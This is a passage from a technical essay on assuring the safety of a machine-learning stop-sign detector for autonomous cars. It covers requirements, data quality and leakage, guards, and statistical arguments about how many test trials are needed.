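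The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The same IoU can correspond to very different errors in metres. Bloomfield and colleagues show that a box 41% too wide and too tall has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a box of the right size shifted by 18% of its width and height. For a sign 75 centimetres wide, the sideways shift is about 14 centimetres. But if the car estimates distance from the sign's apparent size, the oversized box makes a sign 80 metres away seem 23 metres closer. To keep that error below 1.2 metres, the box's width would have to be correct to within 1.5%, which is about a quarter of a pixel for a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view. The car would therefore probably have to get the sign's position from a map or another sensor.

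*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) raises a similar objection to scoring three-dimensional boxes by overlap. A box that fails to cover the near side of an obstacle is especially dangerous, but the score may not reflect this.

### Closing the gap

Paterson and colleagues recognise that the 0.90 threshold needs further justification. They propose to use the video images to calculate distances and show that any overlap bad enough to violate the average-precision requirement also violates the 1.2-metre requirement. This would show only that the ML requirement is no stricter than necessary. Safety depends on the converse, that any sign misplaced by more than 1.2 metres counts as an error in the score. Even then, the average could be good while some signs were badly placed.

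A simpler solution is to keep three separate ML requirements and measure performance against them at the threshold the car will use. They would limit the share of frames with a missed sign, the share with a false sign, and the position error in metres. Bloomfield and colleagues support part of this change, since they consider precision and recall at the chosen threshold more relevant to a safety case than average precision. Average precision remains useful for comparing candidate models.

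Hawkins and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on one measure, although one of their own examples has this weakness. It requires a component to identify the presence of any person in an area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". If accuracy means the proportion of correct answers, as it usually does, a component that never reports anyone will pass whenever fewer than 7% of the images contain a person.

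Separate measures can still miss rare, serious failures. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a safety score for perception systems and compares it with conventional measures. In its tests, precision and recall for object detection both averaged above 0.95. The safety score for objects averaged about 0.7 but fell as low as 0.02 because the system sometimes missed highly critical objects. The two kinds of score agreed in most scenarios, so the conventional ones are informative, but they are least reliable in the cases that matter most to a safety argument.

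The requirement should also define the conditions in which the detector must work. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. The requirement should state whether the detector must achieve its score in each combination or only on average. If a tenth of the frames are foggy, a detector that finds signs in 99% of clear frames and 59% of foggy ones still averages 95%. "High" fog also needs a definition in metres of visibility. If nobody can see a sign 80 metres away, no camera-based detector can meet the requirement, and the team must either exclude such fog from the ODD or have the car drive more slowly. The choice of conditions also affects the data requirements.

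Teams commonly validate the resulting ML requirements by asking domain experts to review them or by simulating a car whose detector meets them. The simulated detector should only just meet the requirements, and the team should try different patterns of error. If the 5% of missed frames are scattered at random, the car will probably stop at every sign, but if they all fall on one sign in twenty, it will drive past that sign. A team that simulated only random misses would approve the requirement without finding that it lets the car drive past signs.

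### How a guard changes the claim

If no practicable detector can meet its requirement alone, the team can add guards. The safety case then has to show that the detector performs well enough only in a smaller set of conditions, rather than throughout the ODD. The team must also show that the guards detect in time when the car has left those conditions, and that the response is safe. If the detector misses one sign in 100 and the guards catch nine out of ten of those misses, the car fails to respond to one sign in 1,000.

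Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks for conditions in which the component performs poorly. A light sensor can detect darkness, but detecting subtler differences from the training images requires a statistical measure of how unfamiliar the input is. A health guard monitors the component's internal state or the stability of its answers. One method makes small changes to the most influential parts of an image and counts how often the answer stays the same. A behaviour guard compares inputs and outputs with set limits. It might reject a stop sign that seems to jump 20 metres between frames, but it can't catch a wrong answer that looks plausible.

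Guards can also intervene too often. Bloomfield and colleagues cite tests on images of German traffic signs in which some methods gave confident wrong answers for fewer than 0.1% of images and confident right answers for just over 80%, which left nearly a fifth with no confident answer. A car that braked whenever it lacked a confident answer would rarely act on a wrong one, but it would create the hazard that the false-sign requirement is meant to control. The requirements for a guard therefore need to limit false alarms as well as missed failures.

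The most serious doubt is whether the guard and the detector will fail together. If both use the same camera, a dirty lens may blind both. The team must therefore measure the "nine out of ten" on the signs that the detector misses, since a guard that works well on ordinary frames may do much worse on those. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that five independent sensors, each with a recall of 0.9, would have a recall of 0.991 by majority vote. But the vote would not help if all five missed a kind of sign that was absent from their training images. In their *TIGARS* report on autonomous road vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) advise against assuming that failures are independent and recommend using experimental data, where possible, to measure how closely they are related.

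Engineers can reduce the dependence by giving the guard a different kind of input and running it on a separate computer. Bloomfield and colleagues also prefer conventional software for the guards, because engineers can verify it more thoroughly. A guard that uses a map of stop signs can meet all three conditions. It could slow the car wherever the map shows a sign, even if the detector misses it. The safety case would then need a claim that the map is up to date, and the detector would still have to find temporary signs without the map's help. Those may be the hardest to detect, so the team could not relax the requirement for them.

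### The planning documents

A reviewer should be able to trace every figure in the ML requirements back to a hazard and forward to the evidence the team intends to collect. AMLAS and the Adelard templates together suggest the following documents.

| Document | What it should contain for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| System, environment and component descriptions | The ODD, with measurable limits; how the decision component uses the detections |
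| Hazard analysis | The criteria for acceptable risk, the method and the experts' qualifications; each way the detector can contribute to an accident |
| Safety requirements allocated to the component | The calculation behind each figure; a table linking requirements to hazards |
| ML safety requirements | Measures, thresholds and conditions, with reasons why meeting them satisfies the allocated requirements |
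| Validation results | Minutes of expert reviews; simulation results, including the patterns of error tried |
| Record of risk controls | The controls considered, and why the team rejected any of them as impracticable |
| Guard requirements | What triggers each guard, how fast it must act and how often it may intervene; an analysis of shared failures |
| Assurance plan | The evidence expected for each claim, who will produce it and an early estimate of how much trial data it will take |

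These documents can go out of date before training has finished. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on perception systems for vehicles. The interviewees described models and sensors that change faster than the documents, so that the written requirements no longer match what the system does and the criteria for passing its tests become obsolete. Interviews with 16 people show how this happens but not how common it is. If the car's manufacturer changes the camera during planning, for example, the new one may have a different resolution or field of view, so the team should recheck the range and position requirements before it collects any training images.

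## What must be shown about the data and the training?

The AMLAS data template contains two claims. The first is that a team whose data met the data requirements could train a model that meets the ML safety requirements, and a written justification supports it. The second is that the team's actual data meet the data requirements, and checks on relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness support it. Paterson and colleagues give five data requirements for the stop-sign detector and sketch a justification for each. Most of these sketches would need more work before a careful reviewer accepted them.

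### The stop-sign data

Relevant data resemble what the component will encounter in use. The team took its images with a different camera from the one on the car, and justifies this by saying that the two cameras perform comparably and have identical resolution. But resolution alone does not determine how large a sign appears in the image. A 75-centimetre sign at 80 metres is about 16 pixels wide if the camera's 1,920 horizontal pixels cover a 60-degree view, and about 8 pixels wide if they cover 100 degrees. The comparison therefore needs to include at least the field of view, the exposure and the behaviour in low light. The most convincing evidence would come from mounting both cameras on one car, driving past the same signs and comparing the detector's results.

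The images also come from Germany, although the car will drive in the UK. The team plans to find and remove images of signs that don't apply on UK roads. This step is necessary, but it doesn't add the missing UK signs, which the detector has to tell apart from stop signs. Stop signs look much the same in both countries, but German ones usually stand on the right of the road and British ones on the left. Mirroring the images would put the signs on the correct side but reverse their lettering. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) reports finding no earlier systematic comparison of how well machines read different sign designs, so there was little research to rely on at the time. The team needs at least some British images for training, and British verification data.

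Accuracy is mostly about labels. Each box must contain the entire stop sign, even if something partly hides it. A box around the whole frame would satisfy this requirement, so box size also needs a limit. Bloomfield and colleagues include one when they say that a box should neither cut off part of an object nor have a very wide border.

The justification is that the labelling staff were trained, particularly in labelling partly obscured vehicles, and that someone checked a random sample of boxes. The training evidence is about vehicles when it should be about signs. The sample is better evidence, provided that the team reports its size. If 1% of boxes were wrong, a random sample of 299 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05), so a sample of that size with no errors is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But errors may be much more common on obscured signs,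 so those need their own sample. Checking boxes also can't reveal a sign that nobody labelled, so the reviewer has to sample whole frames as well.

Paterson and colleagues require balanced data, with an equal number of samples of every sign in the Highway Code. They merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. Merging is reasonable if the car responds to all the wildlife signs in the same way. Imbalance can do harm. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions about driving scenes using a very uneven data set. The models learned the most common answers and gave them even when the visual evidence was missing. A sign detector differs greatly from those models, but it could learn a similar bias.

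Equal numbers are still a poor target for safety. They give a stop sign no more weight than a warning about deer, and they don't specify how many frames should contain no sign, although the detector needs such frames to learn when not to report one. They also hide gaps within a class. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues) gives the example of pedestrians pushing bicycles, who had caused earlier failures and therefore needed enough samples of their own. The hand-held signs that road workers use may also need enough samples of their own.

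Completeness requires samples of every possible combination of rain, fog, glare and the other listed conditions. Covering all 1,728 combinations, some of which are impossible, with 100 images each would take 172,800 images of stop signs alone. The team recorded the conditions in each image and found too few with heavy rain. Counting each condition separately is useful but not enough, because a data set can have many images with fog and many in darkness but none with both.

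The team has too few real images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that simulated input may be unrealistic and that training on it can reinforce invalid behaviour. Software that draws streaks across a dry scene may leave out the drops on the lens, the spray from other cars and the reflections on the road. If the team uses the same software to make its test images, a good result shows only that the detector can handle rain as the software draws it. The team should keep some real heavy-rain images out of training and show that the detector does about as well on them as on the synthetic ones.

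### Collection and curation in the Adelard templates

Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a team starts with a generic data set and adapts it. The team must show that the generic set is large and diverse enough, that someone has validated it and that it contains the relevant features. A separate claim covers curation, which means selecting and preparing the data for the particular application. In the stop-sign example, the team has to turn a German data set into a British one.

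The original purpose of a data set can explain what is missing from it. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) presents a set of 6,957 images covering 200 kinds of sign. The images came from a project to maintain an inventory of signs, so the photographers could work in daylight and avoid bad weather. A team that reused them for a car would still need images taken at night and in rain.

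Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest grouping images by the hazard they relate to, such as signs half-hidden by branches, without using the group labels in training. A reviewer could then find the images relevant to a given hazard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 similarly emphasises two-way links between each AI safety requirement and its data requirements.

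### Three data sets, and leakage between them

AMLAS divides the data into three sets. Developers use the development data to train models and tune their settings, and the internal test data to compare the resulting candidates. A model is first tested on the verification data once they consider it fit for release. Picardi and colleagues want a separate assurance team to create the verification data, look for difficult and rare cases, and share nothing with the developers until the final model exists.

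The internal test data cannot do this job because the developers keep responding to them. If a candidate does badly on signs at dusk, they adjust the training and test again, and after many rounds the model suits those images. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that information can leak even from a withheld test set when a team evaluates one model after another on it. The team may still choose the right model but misjudge its performance. Verification data can become unreliable in the same way. If the detector fails in fog and the developers study the failed images before retraining, the assurance team needs new images of fog.

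Leakage also occurs when nearly the same image ends up in two sets. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) describes a standard German set of sign images whose training images come in groups of 30, each showing one physical sign. If a team assigned such images to training and testing at random, with a quarter for testing, practically every test image would have a near-copy in the training set. The size of the problem can be expressed as a leakage rate:

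*L* = test images with a near-duplicate in the training set / all test images.

*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of images of data-centre hardware, has a leakage rate of 0.75 if its images are split at random and 0 if near-duplicates stay together. Suppose that the stop-sign data had the same rate of 0.75, and that the detector found 99% of the signs it had effectively seen in training but only 85% of new ones. Its test result would be

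0.75 × 99% + 0.25 × 85% = 95.5%.

The detector would pass the 95% requirement, yet on unfamiliar roads it would miss 15% of signs, three times the permitted share.

Even larger effects occur in real driving data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examines models that map lane lines and road edges from a car's sensors. In nuScenes, a widely used data set, around 80% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples came from within five metres of a training sample. When the researchers retrained the best camera-only model and tested it in areas geographically separate from the training areas, its mean average precision fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100. On a larger data set with less overlap, it fell from 65.3 to 55.2. One model trained on the original split drew a side road that none of its images showed, which suggests that it had memorised the place.

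Sign detection probably depends less on memory of a place than mapping does, so the loss might be smaller. But stop signs, unlike cars and pedestrians, stay in place between recordings, so separating recordings by date is not enough. The 2019 traffic-sign dataset groups images taken within 50 metres of one another and keeps each group in a single split. A detector with an 80-metre range may need a greater distance, since two frames taken 60 metres apart can show the same sign. A separate assurance team that collects its own data will still photograph the same signs as the developers if it drives the same route.

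Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker. All six who worked on data, models or their testing had encountered leakage, in industry or in personal or academic projects. One had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them 70/30 at random. Those who had encountered leakage in industry said the team caught it in a feasibility study or pilot, long before production. Some became suspicious because a result looked implausibly good, while others compared images for similarity or grouped them by GPS position. The design and verification engineers tended to think instead about whether the data covered enough scenarios. Ten people at one company are too few to show how common this division is, but the division would be a weakness in AMLAS, which relies on the verification side to keep the data independent.

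### Do measures of data quality predict safe behaviour?

In the mapping study, training a model on four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original, overlapping split, but by at most 0.7 points on separate areas. A team that reported only the number of images would have claimed a large improvement in its data, even though the model's performance in new places hardly changed.

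The link to safety is less well established for the broader properties in the templates, such as completeness and balance. Paterson and colleagues list the justification of the four data properties "from a safety perspective" among their open questions. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) write in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* that the literature has not sufficiently explored how to turn such properties into measurable constraints and verifiable evidence. They propose a framework that connects safety requirements to numerical indicators of data quality. Validating an indicator would require training detectors on data sets with different scores and checking whether better scores lead to fewer dangerous misses. Without that evidence, a good completeness score shows that a team avoided a known mistake, but not how much safer this made the detector.

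### The training argument

Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO as the type of model because others have already used it for perception in autonomous driving. Bloomfield and colleagues would accept published work and operating experience as support, but they also want the argument to address the particular version, including its layers. Although earlier use is a good reason to try a model, it is weak evidence that the model can be trusted. The traffic-light detector that found at most 88.9% of lights was also a version of YOLO.

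The team starts with the weights of a network from an autonomous truck and trains it further on road signs, which is called transfer learning. Paterson and colleagues argue that the driving scenes are similar enough for this to save time without compromising safety. The time saving is plausible, but the safety claim needs its own evidence. The truck network's original training data still affect the new network, so the team has to find out where those data came from and whether they include any of the places in the verification set. It could also train a second network from a different starting point and compare the two.

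Picardi and colleagues consider the usual trial-and-error ML development unacceptable for safety-related systems, and their remedy is the development log. For each round of training, the developers record what they changed, which problem in the last performance report they were addressing, and why they expected the change to help. For example, they might record that the network was memorising its training images, so they introduced dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The log lets new staff learn from failed experiments and lets a reviewer check that the team dealt with the problems it found.

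The log should also show how the training reflects the hazards. In one of Picardi and colleagues' examples, mistaking an adult for a child is a smaller error than mistaking an adult for a tree, so the training should penalise it less. The stop-sign team might similarly set a higher penalty for missing a stop sign than for confusing two wildlife warnings.

The Adelard template treats staff competence as a separate claim. The obvious evidence is certificates and years of experience, which should match the task. A system designer interviewed by Babu and colleagues did not consider leakage because it played no part in designing the architecture. That is reasonable for a designer, but the person who divides the stop-sign images needs to know about leakage.

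### One recipe, many models

Training usually starts from partly random weights and presents the images in random order, so repeating it with the same data and settings produces a different network each time. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the underlying problem underspecification, meaning that the data and training method do not determine a single solution, and that solutions scoring equally well in development can behave differently in use.

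One stop-sign detector might rely on the red octagon and another on the word STOP. When both features are visible, the detectors give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ when the lettering has worn away or snow has covered the sign's edges. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training models that perform similarly on familiar data but differently elsewhere. It concludes that results on familiar data are not a reliable way to choose a model for unfamiliar conditions.

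Paterson and colleagues expect several candidates to meet the requirements. They suggest plotting each candidate's missed signs against its false reports and choosing a Pareto-optimal model, meaning that no other candidate does at least as well on both measures and better on one. If candidate A misses 4% of signs and reports false ones in 0.8% of frames, and candidate B has rates of 3% and 0.9%, both are Pareto-optimal. The choice between them depends on how the car responds to a miss and to a false report. This is a sound way to weigh known errors, but it can't distinguish candidates that differ only in conditions missing from the internal test data. The team should also compare the finalists on worn, snow-covered and half-hidden signs, and closely examine the images they disagree on.

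Choosing the best of many candidates also favours lucky models. Suppose that 20 candidates each have a true detection rate of 94%, just short of the required 95%, and that the team tests them on 1,000 frames. If the frames are independent, each candidate has about a 10% chance of scoring 95% or more. If the candidates' results were also independent of each other, the chance of at least one passing would be about 88%. The real figure would be lower because candidates tested on the same frames tend to have similar results, but the chance of a false pass still grows with the number of candidates. The log should therefore list every candidate the team tested, including the failures. On fresh verification data, the selected candidate would again have only about a 10% chance of passing.

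### Defeaters and their remedies

Bloomfield and colleagues list many reasons to doubt the data and training claims, and they suggest a possible remedy for most of them. The table applies the main doubts to the stop-sign detector and adds some checks.

| Defeater | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The network memorises the signs in its training images | Plan a test stage for it; compare results on training images and on new signs |
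| Unrepresentative samples | Daytime images from Germany stand in for British roads at night | Justify how the team acquired the data; compare conditions in the data with those on UK roads; collect what is missing |
| Irrelevant features | The network responds to the white line at the junction, not the sign | Erase the sign from test images and see whether the detector still reports it |
| Poisoned data | An attacker adds stop signs with a small sticker and labels them as speed limits | Record the source of every image; restrict who can change labels; recheck data from outside suppliers |
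| Unvalidated data | Labellers disagree about signs that are mostly hidden | Write labelling guidance; have a second person check difficult images |
| Unstable answers | A little image noise makes the sign disappear | Test with added noise; combine several different networks |

Some remedies raise new doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that combining more networks may add complexity for little benefit. Poisoned data are especially hard to rule out. Bloomfield and colleagues list them as a defeater, but their summary table gives no specific remedy. A detector poisoned as in the example could pass every ordinary test, because none of the test signs would have the sticker. The safety case would then depend mainly on records of where the images came from and who handled them.

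### The limits of process evidence

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, classes the choice of training data and model type as design-time measures. Burton argues that their effectiveness has to be validated by measuring the trained model's failure rate and investigating its weaknesses. Even then, the team must argue that the measured properties relate to the remaining dangerous failures. Good process evidence can justify starting the tests with more confidence, as in the Adelard sensor template, but it cannot establish that a detector finds 95% of signs. The detector that relies on the octagon and the one that relies on the lettering could have the same data report, the same staff records and almost identical development logs, so a reviewer with only those documents could not tell which would miss a stop sign with worn lettering.

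## How much can tests and trials prove?

Testing both detectors on images of stop signs with worn lettering would distinguish them, which the development records could not do. How much such a test proves depends on how closely the images resemble the car's real surroundings and on how many different signs they show.

### From public benchmark to public road

In the Adelard templates, Bloomfield and colleagues arrange test evidence in layers, from generic data sets, through development data and simulation, to the real environment. The table divides these layers further and applies them to the stop-sign detector.

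| Where the test takes place | What a good result can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | This type of model works well in general and runs fast enough on similar hardware | How accurate it is on this car's roads |
| Application data | The detector finds a stated share of the signs in images like these | Whether the images represent the roads; how the car responds |
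| Virtual simulation | The car copes with dangerous scenes that the team can vary | Whether real images would produce the same behaviour |
| Hardware in the loop (the real computer in an artificial scene) | Timing, wiring and sensors work on the real equipment | How the car behaves outside the laboratory |
| Test track | The whole car responds correctly to real signs | Situations that nobody staged |
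| Public road | The car performs well in real traffic | Rare events, unless the mileage is very large |

Bloomfield and colleagues give example claims, which they call "rather speculative", for several of these levels. One covers only the speed of a version of YOLO that scored at least 0.5 in mean average precision on COCO while processing at least 20 frames a second. They think a score on a generic data set is unlikely to support a claim about accuracy in a particular application, because the images seldom represent that application.

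Application data can support more. From a test in which YOLO found at least 87% of traffic lights, they derive the claim that it finds traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. They add a separate claim that the lights in the data set are representative of those where the car will drive, which can easily be false. One detector they cite had an average precision of 0.85 on German test images but 0.51 on American and 0.55 on Brazilian ones, although its training data came from all three countries.

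In another example from Bloomfield and colleagues, a system took no more than 1.6 seconds to detect each red light in its test, and the stated distance was 80 metres or more. The resulting claim is that the system detects all red lights from farther away than the car's stopping distance. The car that needs 72 metres to stop from 17 metres per second could stop in time if the light was still 80 metres away when the system detected it. But if the 1.6 seconds began at 80 metres, the car was only 53 metres from the light at detection, and the claim is false. The test report therefore has to make clear whether the distance was measured at the start or the end of the 1.6 seconds.

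Simulation lets a team stage accidents without hurting anyone, but it can hide faults. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes how the TIGARS project tested a self-driving golf cart in a virtual street and in a laboratory, where the real cart ran on rollers. The laboratory tests revealed three problems that did not appear in the virtual street. When the cart's camera faced a panel with a printed picture of a car, the network often labelled the whole panel a "bed", probably because of the white space around the picture. After a single brake command, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely. Its laser scanner could also miss an obstacle in the camera's blind spot.

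The virtual tests were also not repeatable because the simulator's timing varied from run to run, which removed one of the main reasons for using a simulator. Many of the faults were in the test equipment, so Bloomfield and colleagues doubt whether a team could trust the results even when they came out as expected.

A test that poorly matches real conditions can produce false failures as well as false passes. Real roads don't have cars printed on white panels, so the network's "bed" answer is weak evidence about how it would perform in traffic. One suggested remedy is to drop the "bed" label and take the network's next most likely answer. That would help the cart pass the laboratory test, but it might not help it recognize real cars.

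A team can check a simulator by recording real approaches to stop signs, rebuilding them virtually and checking whether the detector misses the sign in the same frames. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly recommend a hierarchy of simulations with different levels of fidelity. Agreement on ordinary scenes gives only limited evidence that the simulator is accurate for scenes too dangerous to stage, which are the ones the team most needs it for.

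### How many successes are enough?

Suppose that a detector fails in each trial with probability *p* and that the trials are independent. It gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the team sees no failures, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, every *p* for which that probability is below 5%. The number of trials it needs is

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

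If *n* trials produce no failures, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/*n*. To claim at that confidence level that the detector finds at least 95% of signs, the team needs 59 successes in a row. To claim a false-sign rate under 1%, it needs 299 trials without a false sign. The 95% confidence level means that a detector worse than the claimed limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular detector is good enough.

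These numbers are small, but only a detector much better than its requirement is likely to pass. One that misses 4% of signs satisfies the 95% requirement, yet it has only a 9% chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. Even one that misses 1% would fail almost half the time. The team can allow for a few misses and keep the same confidence by running more trials, such as 93 with at most one miss or 124 with at most two. It has to choose the number of trials in advance, because if it keeps adding trials until the result looks good, it will pass bad detectors more than 5% of the time.

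Stricter targets require much larger samples and very accurate labels. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through an example in which a detector may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without warning the rest of the car. Unlike average precision, this target counts only failures that matter for safety. To meet it with 99.99% confidence, the detector may miss no more than 148 of 100,000 test images of stop signs. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label might hide a miss, the limit drops to 63. If 0.2% were wrong, no result could meet the target, however many images the team collected. Checking only 299 labels would be far too few to rule out an error rate of 0.2%.

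Kläs and colleagues also allow for use outside the intended conditions, as when a car designed for German roads crosses into France. They assume the worst, that the detector always fails there. A guard that catches some of the misses offsets part of this. The complete calculation is

*p*(unsafe) ≤ *p*(test) × (1 − *p*(outside) − *p*(caught)) + *p*(outside),

where *p*(test) is the upper limit on the miss rate from testing. If 0.05% of uses fall outside the intended conditions, the permitted miss rate drops from 0.2% to 0.15%. In their example the guard catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but they count only 30%, the lower limit at the chosen confidence. This raises the permitted miss rate to 0.21%. The calculation is sound, but the 0.05% has to come partly from expert judgement, so the result is less certain than "99.99% confidence" suggests.

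### Why a frame is not a trial

At 17 metres per second, a car covers the last 80 metres before a stop sign in 4.7 seconds. A camera running at 30 frames a second records about 141 frames in that time. A team that counted each frame as a separate trial could therefore collect its 59 successes from one sign in two seconds.

Bloomfield and colleagues noticed such repetition in published results for software that tracks people in video. One tracker missed 24% of people's individual appearances and lost 22% of the people for most of their time in view. If its misses had been independent, it would have lost hardly anyone for that long, so it probably missed the same people repeatedly. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give general reasons why failures cluster. The conditions that cause a failure tend to persist, and a first failure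 can corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely.

A standard formula gives the number of independent frames that a set of related frames is worth:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of frames per sign and ρ is the correlation between results for the same sign. For 100 signs with 141 frames each, *n* is 14,100. If ρ is 0.5, these are worth about 199 independent frames. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 100.

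The team can avoid estimating ρ by counting each physical sign as one trial, which the car passes if it confirms the sign in time to stop. Driving past one sign on ten different days may reveal the effect of weather, but it still counts as one trial. The signs should be a random sample from the roads where the car will drive, since signs on a single street may have the same design, age and overhanging trees.

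Counting signs changes the claim as well as the sample size. A car that confirms 95% of signs fails to confirm one in twenty, which is unlikely to be acceptable. Pai's limit for taxiing aircraft was two unconfirmed signs in 10,000, and supporting that figure would take testing about 15,000 different signs without a failure.

A false report has no real sign that could be counted as a trial. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor and treat each of its decisions, rather than each camera image, as one trial. Even then they consider independence between trials "only approximate, at best". A single billboard could cause a false report in a hundred consecutive frames, so the stop-sign team might instead count stretches of road far enough apart to have no objects in common.

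### Adding the team's earlier confidence

The requirement for 59 successes does not account for anything the team knew before the trials. For the Adelard sensor template, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest conservative Bayesian inference, which includes that knowledge.

In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution represents what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the results, and the results turn it into a posterior distribution. Few teams could justify a complete prior for their detector's failure probability. When trials produce few or no failures, the posterior also depends heavily on the prior's exact shape. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires only a partial prior. The team states its confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit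 on that probability that no real system could beat. Among all the priors that fit these statements, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Suppose that the claim is a failure probability of at most *p*, where *p* is greater than ε, and that the trials produce no failures. The least favourable prior then has only two points. It puts probability θ on ε itself, the worst value that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, where the detector is unacceptable but has the best chance of surviving the trials. After *n* successes, the confidence in the claim is

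*C* = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Suppose the stop-sign team is 90% confident that its detector misses no more than 1% of signs, and wants to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 5%. After 19 successes, the first term is 0.9 × 0.99¹⁹ = 0.744 and the second is 0.1 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.038. The confidence is 0.744 / (0.744 + 0.038), or about 95%, so the team needs 19 signs instead of 59. With a prior confidence of 50% it would need 72 signs, and with 10% it would need 125.

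Zhao and colleagues apply the method to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method requires 69 million if the assessors start with 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if they start with 10%.

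The saving depends on whether anyone can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues assume a car whose learned parts are backed up by a simple conventional safety system that engineers can verify. A camera network alone has no such backup, and its development records are weak support for a figure like 90%. The method is therefore a better reason to build a verifiable safety system than to test a network less. The team must not count the test results that justified the 90% again among the trials. No number of successful trials can support a limit stricter than ε.

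A single miss can sharply lower the team's confidence. Suppose the car misses the twentieth sign, and the team has set the lower limit on the miss rate at one in 10,000 signs. Under what is now the least favourable prior, a detector that met its goal would miss only that rarely, so a miss this early is strong evidence of a bad detector. The team's confidence drops from 95% to under 5%, and it takes another 117 successes to recover. This is the lowest confidence consistent with what the team said it knew. If the team has evidence that even good detectors of this type miss one sign in 500, it can raise the lower limit and lose less confidence after a miss.

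The team should also log the type of every failure. Salako and Muhammad compare records that distinguish missed dangers from false alarms with records that only count failures. In one example, a component fails once after about 900 billion successes. If the type of failure is known, the component needs about 10 trillion more successes to regain 95% confidence, a thousand times as many as it would appear to need from a count of failures alone. The number is higher because a sceptic who knows the failure was a miss can suppose that a good component would almost never miss, even if it sometimes gave false alarms. If the assessors can set a lower limit only on all failures together, no number of further successes restores that confidence. When the record only counts failures, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible division between misses and false alarms and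 using the lowest result.

More testing can reduce confidence if the trials may not be independent. Salako and Zhao warn that unless a team has enough confidence in the system before testing starts, favourable results will eventually count against it. Salako and Muhammad find the same pattern for classifiers, with confidence rising at first and then falling towards zero as the run of successes grows. One would also expect a very long run without failure from a poor detector in persistently easy conditions. A team that has tested a detector on a thousand signs in dry daylight would learn more from a new route or a wet night than from another thousand signs in the same conditions.

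### Weighting failures by the conditions of use

Suppose the detector misses 1% of signs in clear weather, 4% in rain and 20% in fog. If 80% of its approaches to signs are in clear weather, 18% in rain and 2% in fog, it misses

0.80 × 1% + 0.18 × 4% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.9%.

In a region with 72% clear weather and 10% fog, the same detector misses 3.4%. A system's operational profile is the distribution of inputs it receives in use.

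Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply this calculation to very small regions of the input space, called cells:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

Here λ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input, Opᵢ is the probability that this input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the probability of an error within that cell. Opᵢ is estimated from operational data, and λᵢ by sampling many inputs from the cell. The cells are made small enough that every input in a cell can be assumed to have the same correct label.

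The simplest experiment uses points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. The points might stand for red and green traffic lights. The network was wrong on 1.8% of ordinary test points, but the reliability model's estimate of the probability of misclassification was only 0.489%, with an upper limit of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence. An unweighted average over the cells was lower, at 0.298%. Weighting the cells raised the estimate because the errors cluster near the boundary between the two labels, where inputs are also common.

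The upper limit looks too precise. The published variance is 0.000004, and the paper's formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate. That gives 0.88%, so the published limit is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation rather than the variance.

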